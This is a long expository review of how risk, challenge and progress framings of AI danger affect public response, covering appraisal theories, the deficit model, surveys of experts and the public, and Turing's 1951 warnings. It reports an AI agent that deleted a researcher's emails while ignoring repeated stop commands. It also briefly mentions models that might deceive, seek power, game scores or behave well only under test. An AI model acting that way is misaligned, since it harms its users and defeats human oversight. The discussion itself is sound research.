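# Presenting dangerous machines as a challenge or as a risk: how the public and researchers respond

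## The two framings and how people appraise a danger

People who warn about a dangerous machine can use a risk framing or a challenge framing. A risk framing presents the danger mainly as the chance and size of a harm. A challenge framing presents it mainly as a demanding problem that people can work on and may solve. Company announcements and advertisements often use a progress framing, which presents mainly the benefits of a technology and leaves out or plays down the danger.

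The choice matters most today for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and company leaders believe that advanced AI could escape human control. They worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. They want the public to take this danger seriously and capable people to work on it. One wording may not serve both purposes, because an alarming message may discourage people and an encouraging one may leave them thinking that the danger is small. Psychologists have studied both possibilities for decades, though mostly outside AI, in settings such as exams, vaccination and road safety.

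### Emphasis and equivalence

Framing means presenting the same subject so that some considerations stand out over others. Scholars have used the word loosely, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found no single good definition in *The Psychology of Framing*, a long research review. For messages, they quote the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing in terms of "selection and salience". A writer selects certain parts of a situation and makes them prominent, which favours one view of what the problem is or what to do about it. They also distinguish the frame in a message, which is all a writer controls, from the frame in a person's mind.

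Equivalence framing words the same quantity in different ways. The standard example is minced beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People who see the "lean" label rate the beef as less greasy and better tasting, and the label still makes a difference after they taste it. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations, so the two messages contain different information. For example, one article on immigration might focus on wages and another on family reunion.

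Suppose that a machine ignores two stop commands in every hundred. A writer can say that it obeys 98% of the time or that it fails 2% of the time, and this is equivalence framing. A challenge framing adds the claim that engineers can fix the fault, which does not follow from the number and may be false. The choice between risk framing and challenge framing is therefore always a matter of emphasis. Flusberg and colleagues regard most framing effects as sensible responses to different information, so a reader who responds differently to the two need not be irrational. A critic can also attack a challenge framing on the facts, because it misleads if no solution is in reach.

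### One incident, worded three ways

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps on its user's behalf, deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, but on her real inbox it lost her instruction to ask before acting and deleted everything. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue repeatedly tried to stop it remotely before she went to the computer and stopped it there. Her messages included "do not do that" and several longer phrases containing "stop". Another user later told her that "stop" alone would have worked, according to PC Gamer's *I had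 to run to my Mac mini*.

A writer could present this as a risk:

> AI agents can ignore an order to stop. One deleted hundreds of a researcher's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end the deletion. An agent with access to a company's payments could do far more damage before anyone reached it.

Or as a challenge:

> Nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent obey a stop command every time. One agent worked properly for weeks, then lost a key instruction when its user moved it to a larger inbox. Keeping an instruction in force through a long task and building a stop control that works from anywhere are both hard problems, but engineers can make progress on them.

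Or as progress:

AI agents can now run for weeks, sorting files and drafting plans while their owners sleep. One early user had a mishap when she gave her agent a bigger job, and she blamed it on a beginner's mistake.

The risk version adds a scenario involving payments that did not happen. It omits the weeks of good behaviour and the possibility that a single word would have ended the episode. It gives readers a reason to worry, and perhaps to favour limits on such agents, but doesn't suggest anything specific they could do.

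The challenge version adds the claim that engineers can make progress, but the incident itself provides no evidence for this. It leaves out the lost emails. It also calls for skilled work, so readers who are not engineers have no obvious part in it.

The progress version reduces the ignored orders to a "mishap" and omits the fact that the weeks of smooth running took place in a test inbox. It leaves readers with nothing to do but be patient and eventually become customers.

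Real texts about agents fall into the same patterns. The OECD summary closes on the risks of autonomous systems that misbehave. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent had done "eight hours of work while you slept". In the same article, Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, explains that a system that gets 95% of its steps right becomes chaotic over a 20-step task. If the errors are independent, the system completes all 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To do so 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. Anadkat expected agents to improve as measurement methods improved. This is close to a challenge framing at its best, because the complaint comes with a target that somebody could work towards.

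### From appraisal to action

The usual explanation of why such wording would change what people do starts with the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who held that events cause stress only through how people appraise them. *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) describes two judgements. In primary appraisal, a person asks whether anything they care about is at stake, such as their health, their self-respect or the safety of someone they love. In secondary appraisal, they ask what they can do about it: change the situation, accept it, find out more, or hold back. Together, the two judgements determine whether the person sees mainly a threat, meaning possible harm or loss, or mainly a challenge, meaning a chance of mastery or gain.

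The person then copes by working on the source of the trouble (problem-focused coping) or by managing their own distress (emotion-focused coping). Most people do both. In an earlier study of middle-aged adults, Folkman and Lazarus found both kinds in over 98% of stressful encounters. People used more problem-focused coping when they thought they could change the situation and more emotion-focused coping when they thought they could not. The 1986 study followed 75 married couples in California and asked each spouse, on five occasions, about the most stressful event of the past week. How people coped varied with what was at stake and the options they saw.

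This is decent evidence about ordinary life. However, the couples were white and fairly prosperous, they reported on themselves, and their troubles had already happened. Nobody asked them about a danger to humanity that was still years away, so applying the theory to AI risk is an extrapolation.

Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka turned the two judgements into a comparison between the demands of a situation and the person's resources. *The Robust Nature of the Biopsychosocial Model Challenge and Threat* (Blascovich, Mendes and colleagues, 2003) breaks demands down into danger, uncertainty and required effort. Resources are skills, knowledge, temperament and help from others. People appraise a situation as a challenge when they judge that they can meet the demands and may gain by doing so, and as a threat when they judge that the demands exceed their resources and may bring harm. Under challenge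 the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax, while under threat the heart's output barely changes and the vessels stay as they were or tighten.

In one of their experiments, everybody practised a task until they had mastered it. Half then performed that task and half performed an unfamiliar one, all before the same audience. Those performing the practised task showed the challenge pattern, and the others showed the threat pattern. The researchers changed people's resources by training them, which is a much stronger intervention than telling them that they would cope.

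Wright and Kirby, two critics of the model, objected that danger and uncertainty overlap too much to be tested separately. Blascovich and colleagues replied that a terminally ill patient faces danger with no uncertainty, though they conceded that their notion of demand may be too broad. They also restrict the model to situations in which a person is actively performing towards a goal, which is a more serious limit for present purposes. The model therefore covers a researcher trying to build a reliable stop control, but not someone who is only reading about the problem.

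A framing also does not reliably produce the appraisal that shares its name. Chen and Qu (2021), in *Opportunity or Risk?*, gave 97 students a memory task and described it as a chance to win a bonus, as a risk of ending up among the worst, or neutrally. The risk wording raised threat appraisal. The opportunity wording improved performance but did not change challenge appraisal, at least on the study's two-question measure. The two appraisals are also not opposite ends of one scale, because Zhang, Long and Chen (2026), in *When AI threatens future careers*, found that the prospect of losing work to AI raised both students' sense of challenge and their sense of being blocked.

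A theory of messages fits the reader at breakfast better. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed one in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message that describes a serious harm and recommends a way to avoid it. Earlier theories could explain why more frightening messages persuaded more people in some studies, but not why they backfired in others. Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results. The model has two stages, which *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, describes in order.

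The reader first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. Witte calls the result "threat", but "risk perception" is less ambiguous here because Lazarus and Blascovich use "threat appraisal" for a judgement that also takes resources into account. If risk perception is low, the reader ignores the message. If it is high, the reader feels fear and goes on to judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

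When efficacy is high, people try to control the danger by looking for information, forming intentions and acting. When it is low, they control their fear instead, which leaves the danger unchanged. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, which applies the model to students, lists the usual forms of fear control as avoiding the subject, playing it down and rejecting the message. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) drew the practical lesson that people who write warnings must prompt action without frightening their readers unduly.

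Witte's model comes from health, where the recommended response is usually small and personal, such as getting vaccinated. Most people have no such remedy for the danger from advanced AI, so the model implies that a strong warning that recommends no action will often lead to fear control. A challenge framing is largely a message about efficacy, but it covers only part of it. Hearing that "engineers can solve this" may persuade a retired teacher that a response would work, but not that they could carry it out themselves.

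### What the theories predict

The first prediction is that risk framing raises concern. All three theories imply this, but so does common sense, so it is a poor test of any of them. More interestingly, the same wording may also lower people's sense of control. Flusberg and colleagues describe research in which war metaphors made social problems feel more urgent. In an experiment they also describe, people who read about a man's "battle" with cancer agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than people who read about his "journey". If warnings about AI work the same way, people could report more concern in surveys while becoming resigned to the danger.

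The most important prediction of these theories is that challenge framing raises engagement only among people who believe they have the means to respond. Challenge wording should therefore engage a machine learning student a good deal and a bus driver hardly at all, unless the text also gives the driver something to do, such as supporting a particular law. If the wording engaged both equally, that would be evidence against the appraisal theories, and the simpler idea that people like hopeful messages would explain the result just as well.

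The last prediction, that challenge framing lowers the perceived severity of the harm, is less certain. Danger is one of the demands in Blascovich and Tomaka's comparison, so a text that makes the demands look manageable may do so by making the danger look smaller. Readers may also infer that a problem clever people expect to solve cannot be very dangerous. But they may instead infer that a problem is serious if the ablest engineers find it hard and give up other work for it. Theory does not settle whether perceived severity falls or rises, so an experiment has to measure it.

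The second and third predictions can also conflict in the same reader. In Witte's model, people consider efficacy only after they perceive a serious risk. A challenge framing that reassures readers too much would therefore fail to engage them.

### How large the effects are, and on what

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Public argument about AI also contains many competing frames, so these small effects are the better guide to what a single article or speech can do.

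*Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Robin Nabi and colleagues, combines 25 results from 5,772 people to estimate how framing affects emotion. It compares messages about what people gain by acting with messages about what they lose by failing to act. Gain wording produced more positive emotion (*d* = 0.31), and loss wording produced more negative emotion (*d* = 0.22). Here *d* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At a *d* of 0.31, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above roughly 62% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Gain and loss framing differs from challenge and risk framing, but these results don't suggest that a change of wording will transform how people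 feel about AI.

Concern about AI, support for regulating it and willingness to do something about it need to be measured separately, because people's attitudes don't always match their behaviour. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that what people think about a subject differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The paper draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions. The vast majority of the database's questions on public opinion concern what people think, so there is little evidence on what they do.

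An effect on one outcome may not carry over to the next. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for regulation. Support depended more on trust, perceived risk and whether people thought the policies adequate. Similarly, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety experiments, treats fear and behaviour as separate outcomes and cites psychologists who doubt that emotions directly cause behaviour. They argue, for example, that you cannot predict from fear alone whether people will sell their shares or start running.

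In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction from AI have not produced sustained mobilisation. They are from advocacy and campaign organisations with a professional interest in what mobilises people. They blame several things, including people's reluctance to think about death and their poor intuition for exponential growth. Fear control could also explain a lack of sustained mobilisation, as could the simpler possibility that most people have had nothing specific to join.

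### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to test a challenge framing of AI danger by that name. The closest work may be *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social problems. It looks for ways to discuss AI's harms with a public that tends to see technology as a convenient tool and often overlooks the scoring systems behind public decisions. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group sessions and survey experiments. However, the research concerns present social harms rather than machines that people cannot control.

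Most other experiments use hopeful, progress or technical wording in place of a challenge framing. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues compared "social progress" with "Pandora's box" in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared good and bad news about AI's effect on the environment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in work summarised by the University of Zurich, asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a question about which danger to stress.

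A stand-in for the challenge framing is weaker evidence because it changes several things at once. A "social progress" text differs from a "Pandora's box" text in its mood, the benefits it mentions and whether it mentions any danger. If readers of the progress text support AI more, the missing danger could explain the whole difference. A challenge framing still mentions the danger, so it could even have the opposite effect. Progress wording should lower concern and give people less reason to act, whereas challenge wording, if the theory is right, should leave much of the concern in place and draw in those who think they can help. Technical wording, another stand-in, may put off lay readers simply because it is hard to read.

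A direct test would hold the facts constant, including the stated size of the danger, and vary only whether the text focuses on the harm or on the work of preventing it. It would include people with and without relevant skills, and give some of each group a concrete way to help. It would separately measure perceived severity, efficacy, concern, support for policy and some real action.

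## Whether danger, or only fear, comes from not understanding

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people fear new technologies mainly because they do not understand them. If that is true of AI, good teaching matters more than careful wording, and concern should fade as the public learns. Some computer scientists, however, have argued that the real problem is the ignorance of the makers, who build machines they cannot explain. If they are right, concern should grow as the public learns more. People often confuse these two claims, which sound alike.

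### The public's ignorance and the makers' ignorance

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex". In his stories, ordinary people worry that robots will replace or rule them, although engineers build a law against harming humans into every robot. The manufacturers treat the fear as a misunderstanding, and sometimes hide the truth because they expect the public to take it badly. But the fear is sometimes justified. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a space base uses robots with a weakened version of this law, and the authorities keep that secret because they know how people would react. One of the robots becomes dangerous. If the public in that story knew what the experts know, it would be more afraid, and reasonably so.

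Researchers who study public opinion on science call this idea the deficit model. It holds that people fear a technology because they know too little about it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how the model arose. Scientists and governments in North America and Europe worried that a more sceptical public would lead to cuts in research funding. When research in the 1980s showed that most people knew little textbook science, ignorance seemed to explain the scepticism. According to the model, people who understood the science behind nuclear energy or microwave cooking would object less to these technologies, and their opinions would move closer to those of experts.

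Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried that the people who make programs may not understand them. The chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" in his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes how teams of programmers patch and extend a large program for years. By the time an organisation depends on the program, most of the programmers who wrote it have left and nobody who remains can explain the whole. The staff are afraid to change its rules and cannot tell whether its results are right, but they keep acting on them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had given a similar warning in 1960, which the computer scientist Arthur Samuel rejected.

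A system is usually called opaque when even its makers cannot explain in detail how it works. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that modern AI is opaque in a deeper way than older software. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody chose each step. AI developers instead set up a training process, and the model's abilities emerge in billions of numbers that nobody wrote. When the model summarises a document, the developers cannot say exactly why it picks one word over another.

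Amodei thinks outsiders are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their models work. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and developers who cannot read its internal workings cannot find such a tendency or rule it out. He adds that this lack of understanding makes the danger hard to argue about. Because nobody can catch a model planning a deception, the case for the danger rests on theory, which some people find convincing and others laughable. His remedy is interpretability, research into what the numbers inside a model represent. He hoped it would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

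Something we don't understand is not necessarily dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, relying on what they had seen it do to patients. But not understanding a system removes one way of finding faults before they cause harm. That loss is serious when the other ways are weak, as testing is if a system can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

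According to the deficit model, people should become calmer as they learn. If Weizenbaum and Amodei are right, people who learn how AI is made should become more alarmed, because they will soon discover that its developers cannot fully explain how it works. Their alarm should last until researchers can explain it. Whether it fades then depends on whether the researchers find a harmless system or a treacherous one.

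Both claims could be true. People may have some foolish fears and lack some sensible ones, and a good course on AI would then replace the foolish fears with sensible ones. If researchers asked only "How worried are you about AI?" before and after the course, they might find no change.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study what makes a hazard feel risky. In their psychometric approach to risk perception, participants rated many activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, whether it could kill many people at once, and how well it is understood. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which ratings rise and fall together across hazards.

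Slovic described two main dimensions of perceived risk in *Perception of Risk* (1987). "Dread" combines horror with lack of control, deadly consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines newness, invisibility, delayed harm and poor understanding. A hazard can score high on one and low on the other. Passenger plane crashes evoke dread although people understand what happens in them, while microwave ovens seemed new and mysterious at the time but evoked little dread.

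The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation. Its score for "unknown" predicted these responses much less well. Unfamiliarity matters more after an accident, because people may see even a small one as a sign of worse to come if nobody seems to understand the system. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed few people, if any, but had enormous consequences for the industry.

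The early questionnaires also separated the two kinds of ignorance, with one question about how well the people exposed to a risk understood it and another about how well science did. Teaching can change the public's understanding, but scientific understanding changes only through research. Neither necessarily affects dread, because a person who understands a nuclear reactor still knows that an accident could spread radiation over a city. Even excellent teaching may therefore leave much of their concern in place.

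A warning that AI could cause extinction appeals mainly to dread. A warning that AI is opaque probably raises both dread and the sense that the risk is unknown, because people cannot be confident of controlling a machine that its makers do not understand. This is an inference from studies of other hazards. Those studies mostly compared the average ratings of different hazards, so they do not show how one person's concern changes as they learn more.

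### Textbook knowledge and attitudes to science

The largest body of evidence on the deficit model comes from surveys that quiz people on science. Allum and colleagues analysed the raw data from 193 national surveys, covering 40 countries from 1989 to 2004. The surveys tested factual knowledge with true-or-false statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked about attitudes to science in general or to particular subjects such as nuclear power and genetically modified food. For each pairing of a quiz with a set of attitudes, the researchers estimated how strongly knowledge predicted favourable views among people of the same age, sex and level of education. They then combined the 499 estimates.

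The overall coefficient was 0.08, so someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above another person's would be 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable, a very small difference. For general knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the coefficient was 0.14. The link hardly varied between countries or over time. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) later looked for the link in 144 countries, using a 2018 survey, and found a positive correlation in all but one.

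The deficit model is therefore partly right, but the link between knowledge and attitudes varies by subject. General scientific knowledge predicted attitudes to nuclear power about as well as it predicted attitudes to science as a whole. The nuclear result is the closest to fear of a machine, since some of the questions were about how dangerous nuclear power stations are. But the predicted coefficient was only about 0.03 for genetically modified food and slightly below zero for environmental science. For knowledge of biology and genetics, the coefficient for genetically modified food was higher, at about 0.07. Knowledge of the particular technology seems to matter more than general education in science, which is a reason not to draw conclusions about AI from these quizzes.

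Knowledge may also make opinions firmer without making them more favourable. Allum and colleagues describe a British study by Evans and Durant in which better-informed people held more consistent attitudes, but those who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos. They also describe one by Martin and Tait in which high levels of knowledge about agricultural biotechnology went with both very positive and very negative views, so an average across such a group would hide most of the effect of knowledge.

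### Which comes first

None of these surveys can show that learning about a technology makes people more favourable to it, and Allum and colleagues deliberately avoid saying so. People who already like a technology may read more about it, or something else, such as their values, may lead them both to like it and to read about it. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but they could not adjust for anything the surveys didn't measure.

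Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, mostly approved of it. Many commentators concluded that the rest would approve once they had heard more. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that tested this conclusion on about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. The finished article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), appeared in print in February 2009.

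About 1,500 participants read only a short description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then judged whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, on a four-point scale with higher scores being more favourable.

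The extra information barely changed the average, at 2.65 compared with 2.66, but it made people with different values disagree more. Participants who favoured both individual freedom and clear social ranks averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while those who favoured collective responsibility and equality averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. People who had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology did not become more favourable on average, although the deficit model predicts that they would.

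The shifts are small, at 0.16 of a point each, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to count as statistically significant. A defender of the deficit model could add that two paragraphs teach people very little. The paragraphs also covered what nanotechnology might do, with little about how it works. Still, if a balanced summary of benefits and risks reliably made people more favorable to nanotechnology, the average should have shown a difference, and it did not.

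The experiment also helps to explain the polls. Among participants who had not read the extra paragraphs, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology could not have reduced those other worries, so Kahan and colleagues concluded that some other influence made these people both relaxed about risks and curious about new technology. Individualistic values were one likely influence. White people, men and people with more education were also more likely to know about nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), a press release from Pew Charitable Trusts, Kahan said the polls "have been confusing cause with effect".

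A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Of 1,000 people, 300 are enthusiastic about technology in general. Among these enthusiasts, 90% approve of nanotechnology, compared with 40% of the others, and reading about it never changes anyone's mind. Half of the enthusiasts, or 150 people, have read about it, but only 5% of the others, or 35 people, have. Of these 185 readers, 135 enthusiasts and 14 others approve, which makes 81%. Of the 815 people who have read nothing about it, 401 approve, which makes 49%. A poll would find a large gap between readers and non-readers, close to the one in the real data, even though reading had no effect.

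The same problem affects any survey that compares concern about AI with knowledge of it. People who are comfortable with AI may use it more and so learn more, while worried people may read about its dangers. Both groups would then know more than average. To find out how learning affects concern, researchers have to choose at random who gets a lesson about AI.

### Using AI, understanding it and knowing the case against it

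Knowing about AI can mean at least three things. A person may know how to use it, such as how to get a good draft out of a chatbot. They may know how it works, including what training is and why a model can sound sure of something false. Or they may know the arguments about its risks, for example that a system rewarded for high scores may learn to game the scoring. Educators make similar distinctions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme with three questions: how the technology works, what its effects are and how to use it.

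A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans stories about a fictional chatbot that failed in various ways. Participants were generally aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that start earlier, such as careless collection of training data. Li and colleagues infer that someone can be good at using AI without knowing about harmful practices in how companies build it. A frequent user may therefore be calm because they have seen only the finished product.

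In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied knowledge of how AI works and some knowledge of good practice and regulation. They first asked people to guess whether those who know more about AI want to use it more. In four groups, 64% to 74% said yes. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

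Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. In one of them, 234 American students took a 25-question test on AI and said how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. For each extra correct answer, willingness fell by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, so students ten answers apart differed by about half a point. The result held without the 42% of students who failed an attention check. In a study of 401 adults, those with lower scores also reported having used AI more often in the previous six months. That result is harder to explain away, because using AI should, if anything, teach people about it.

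Another of the studies compared 27 countries and found that people were less keen on AI where AI talent was more plentiful. This evidence is weaker because the talent index counted things such as job titles and online programming activity, which are poor measures of what ordinary citizens know, and because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. The link was smaller but still present after adjustment for income, education and life expectancy.

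Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by a sense of magic. People who do not know how a program can write a poem are more likely to feel awe when it does, and the awe makes them want to use it. Weizenbaum similarly wrote in 1966, about his early chatbot ELIZA, that a program loses its magic once somebody explains its workings in plain language. Tully and colleagues' explanation also fits the results for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. These tasks inspire little awe, and in one experiment the people who knew more about AI were more willing to hand them over.

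People who want to use AI may still be afraid of it, however. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were readier to adopt it, yet they also thought it less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Their greater fear gives the deficit model some support, but it did not stop them from being readier to adopt AI, and the link between low knowledge and readiness became stronger when the researchers controlled for fear. Sales figures and user numbers are therefore a poor measure of whether the public feels safe.

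Other studies disagree about whether knowledge raises or lowers perceived risk. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe German research by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also cite a study by Horowitz and colleagues in which people with more knowledge and experience were more likely to support self-driving cars and robotic surgery, but not autonomous weapons. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

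The different measures may explain some of this. A test on algorithms measures technical understanding, while people who know a lot about ChatGPT may have learned much of it from news about its failures. Tully and colleagues did not design their tests to measure whether people had encountered the arguments about loss of control, which is the knowledge most relevant to existential risk. Someone can know those arguments well and fail a test on how training works, or pass it without having come across them.

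### Experts and the public

AI experts know more than the public about how AI works, so the deficit model predicts that they will be calmer. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. They used the psychometric approach, but asked about many possible futures of one technology. Each person rated 15 statements out of a pool of 71, such as that AI will create many jobs or that humans will lose control of it. These are the averages, on a scale from −100 to +100:

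| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likely within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Positive or negative overall | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI and saw less risk and more benefit. Still, their average rating for risk was above the neutral point, and their overall judgement was very slightly negative. The averages depend on which statements the researchers chose, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either group's average alone.

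Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much perceived risk and benefit each contributed to the overall judgement. Among the public, a person who saw ten points more risk was about 3.6 points more negative overall, and a person who saw ten points more benefit was about 7 points more positive. Among the experts, the figures were about 2 and 6.2. Benefit counted roughly twice as much as risk for the public and three times as much for the experts, mainly because the experts gave risk less weight.

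People who saw more risk generally saw less benefit, and this link was stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Slovic and other psychologists had found this pattern for many technologies. One explanation is that a general feeling for or against a technology influences both judgements, and that people who know the details can judge risk and benefit separately. If so, knowledge changes how people judge AI as well as whether they favour or oppose it.

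But the comparison does not show that expertise causes calm. The researchers found their experts through personal contacts and addresses in journals and conference papers. Of the 119 people in the expert group, 93 were men and half were younger than 37, while the public sample was about half women and had a median age of 51. People who dislike AI seldom make a career of it, and people who work on it have reasons to think well of it. Also, only 57 of the group described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they had basic knowledge or were "well-informed".

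The experts' knowledge may also not cover some of the statements. They thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or that people would lose control of it. They may be right, but people can be skilled at building AI without having studied that question, and many AI researchers are unfamiliar with basic concepts in AI safety. In Slovic's early studies, experts' ratings of risk roughly followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. No such record exists for human extinction, so experts could not judge that risk from AI in the same way.

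### An explanation that calms people

The FrameWorks Institute came closer to testing the effect of an explanation. Before its larger experiments on AI's social harms, it gave each of 250 people one of five short definitions of AI. All five described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and one added that AI lacks the awareness that humans have. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is designed to search for patterns in data". Their answers moved towards the ones the institute considers correct, and 21% said their understanding had changed.

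This pilot provides little evidence about fear because it did not ask people how worried they were. Every participant also read a definition and answered the same questions twice, so they may partly have been guessing what the researchers wanted. In a later experiment that included a group that read nothing, a description of the human work behind AI reduced the belief that AI does not need humans by 4% to 6%.

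The evidence on fear comes from focus groups and interviews by the FrameWorks Institute. Some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The institute reports that they seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious, and that the conversation moved on to how people could control it. The deficit model predicts this, but the groups were small and the institute was judging the mood of a discussion.

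The reassuring fact that machines lack human feelings has little to do with the danger. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did not need to be conscious to ignore her orders to stop. Warnings about loss of control concern what a system does and whether anybody can stop it, so they would hold even if no machine ever had feelings. The institute treats existential fears as a misconception that distracts people from bias and injustice, so it counts a decline in those fears as a success. It does recognise a different risk, that the wording may lead people to think of a machine without human feelings as objective and free of error.

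The definition also left out the fact that worries Amodei. Another one-sentence definition could be, "AI is a computer process that learns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot fully explain what it has learned." This is also true, simple and about how AI works, but readers would probably find it less comforting. A lesson's effect on people's fear of AI therefore probably depends on which facts the teacher picks, and that choice is a form of framing. An experiment comparing transparent with opaque AI at work bears on part of this question, but a workplace system that nobody can explain is a much smaller danger than the one Amodei describes.

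## Warnings about computers, nuclear power and gene splicing before 2000

Long before today's debate about AI, people warned that computers, nuclear power stations and altered genes could get out of control. Computer scientists argued about the warning on computers for a few months and then mostly ignored it. American support for nuclear power shrank over two decades. Biologists stopped some of their own experiments, wrote safety rules and went back to work. The people who gave these warnings also presented the danger in different ways, but that may not be why the results differed.

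### Turing on machines taking control

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, discussed the danger on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. In the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he responded to Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a computer does only what people order, but he saw no reason to assume that they know what their orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the planter understands germination.

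Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it under control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He compared this to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because people have lived with those animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Speakers on the subject usually comforted their listeners by naming some human quality that no machine could imitate, but Turing refused to do so.

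In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing argued that machines would soon outstrip human beings because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Turing's warning is odd in that he gave loss of control only one sentence, proposed no precautions and hoped the work would go ahead, partly because trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think. He seems to have enjoyed imagining intellectuals worrying about their jobs. Historians still disagree about whether he was joking, mocking those intellectuals or making a serious forecast.

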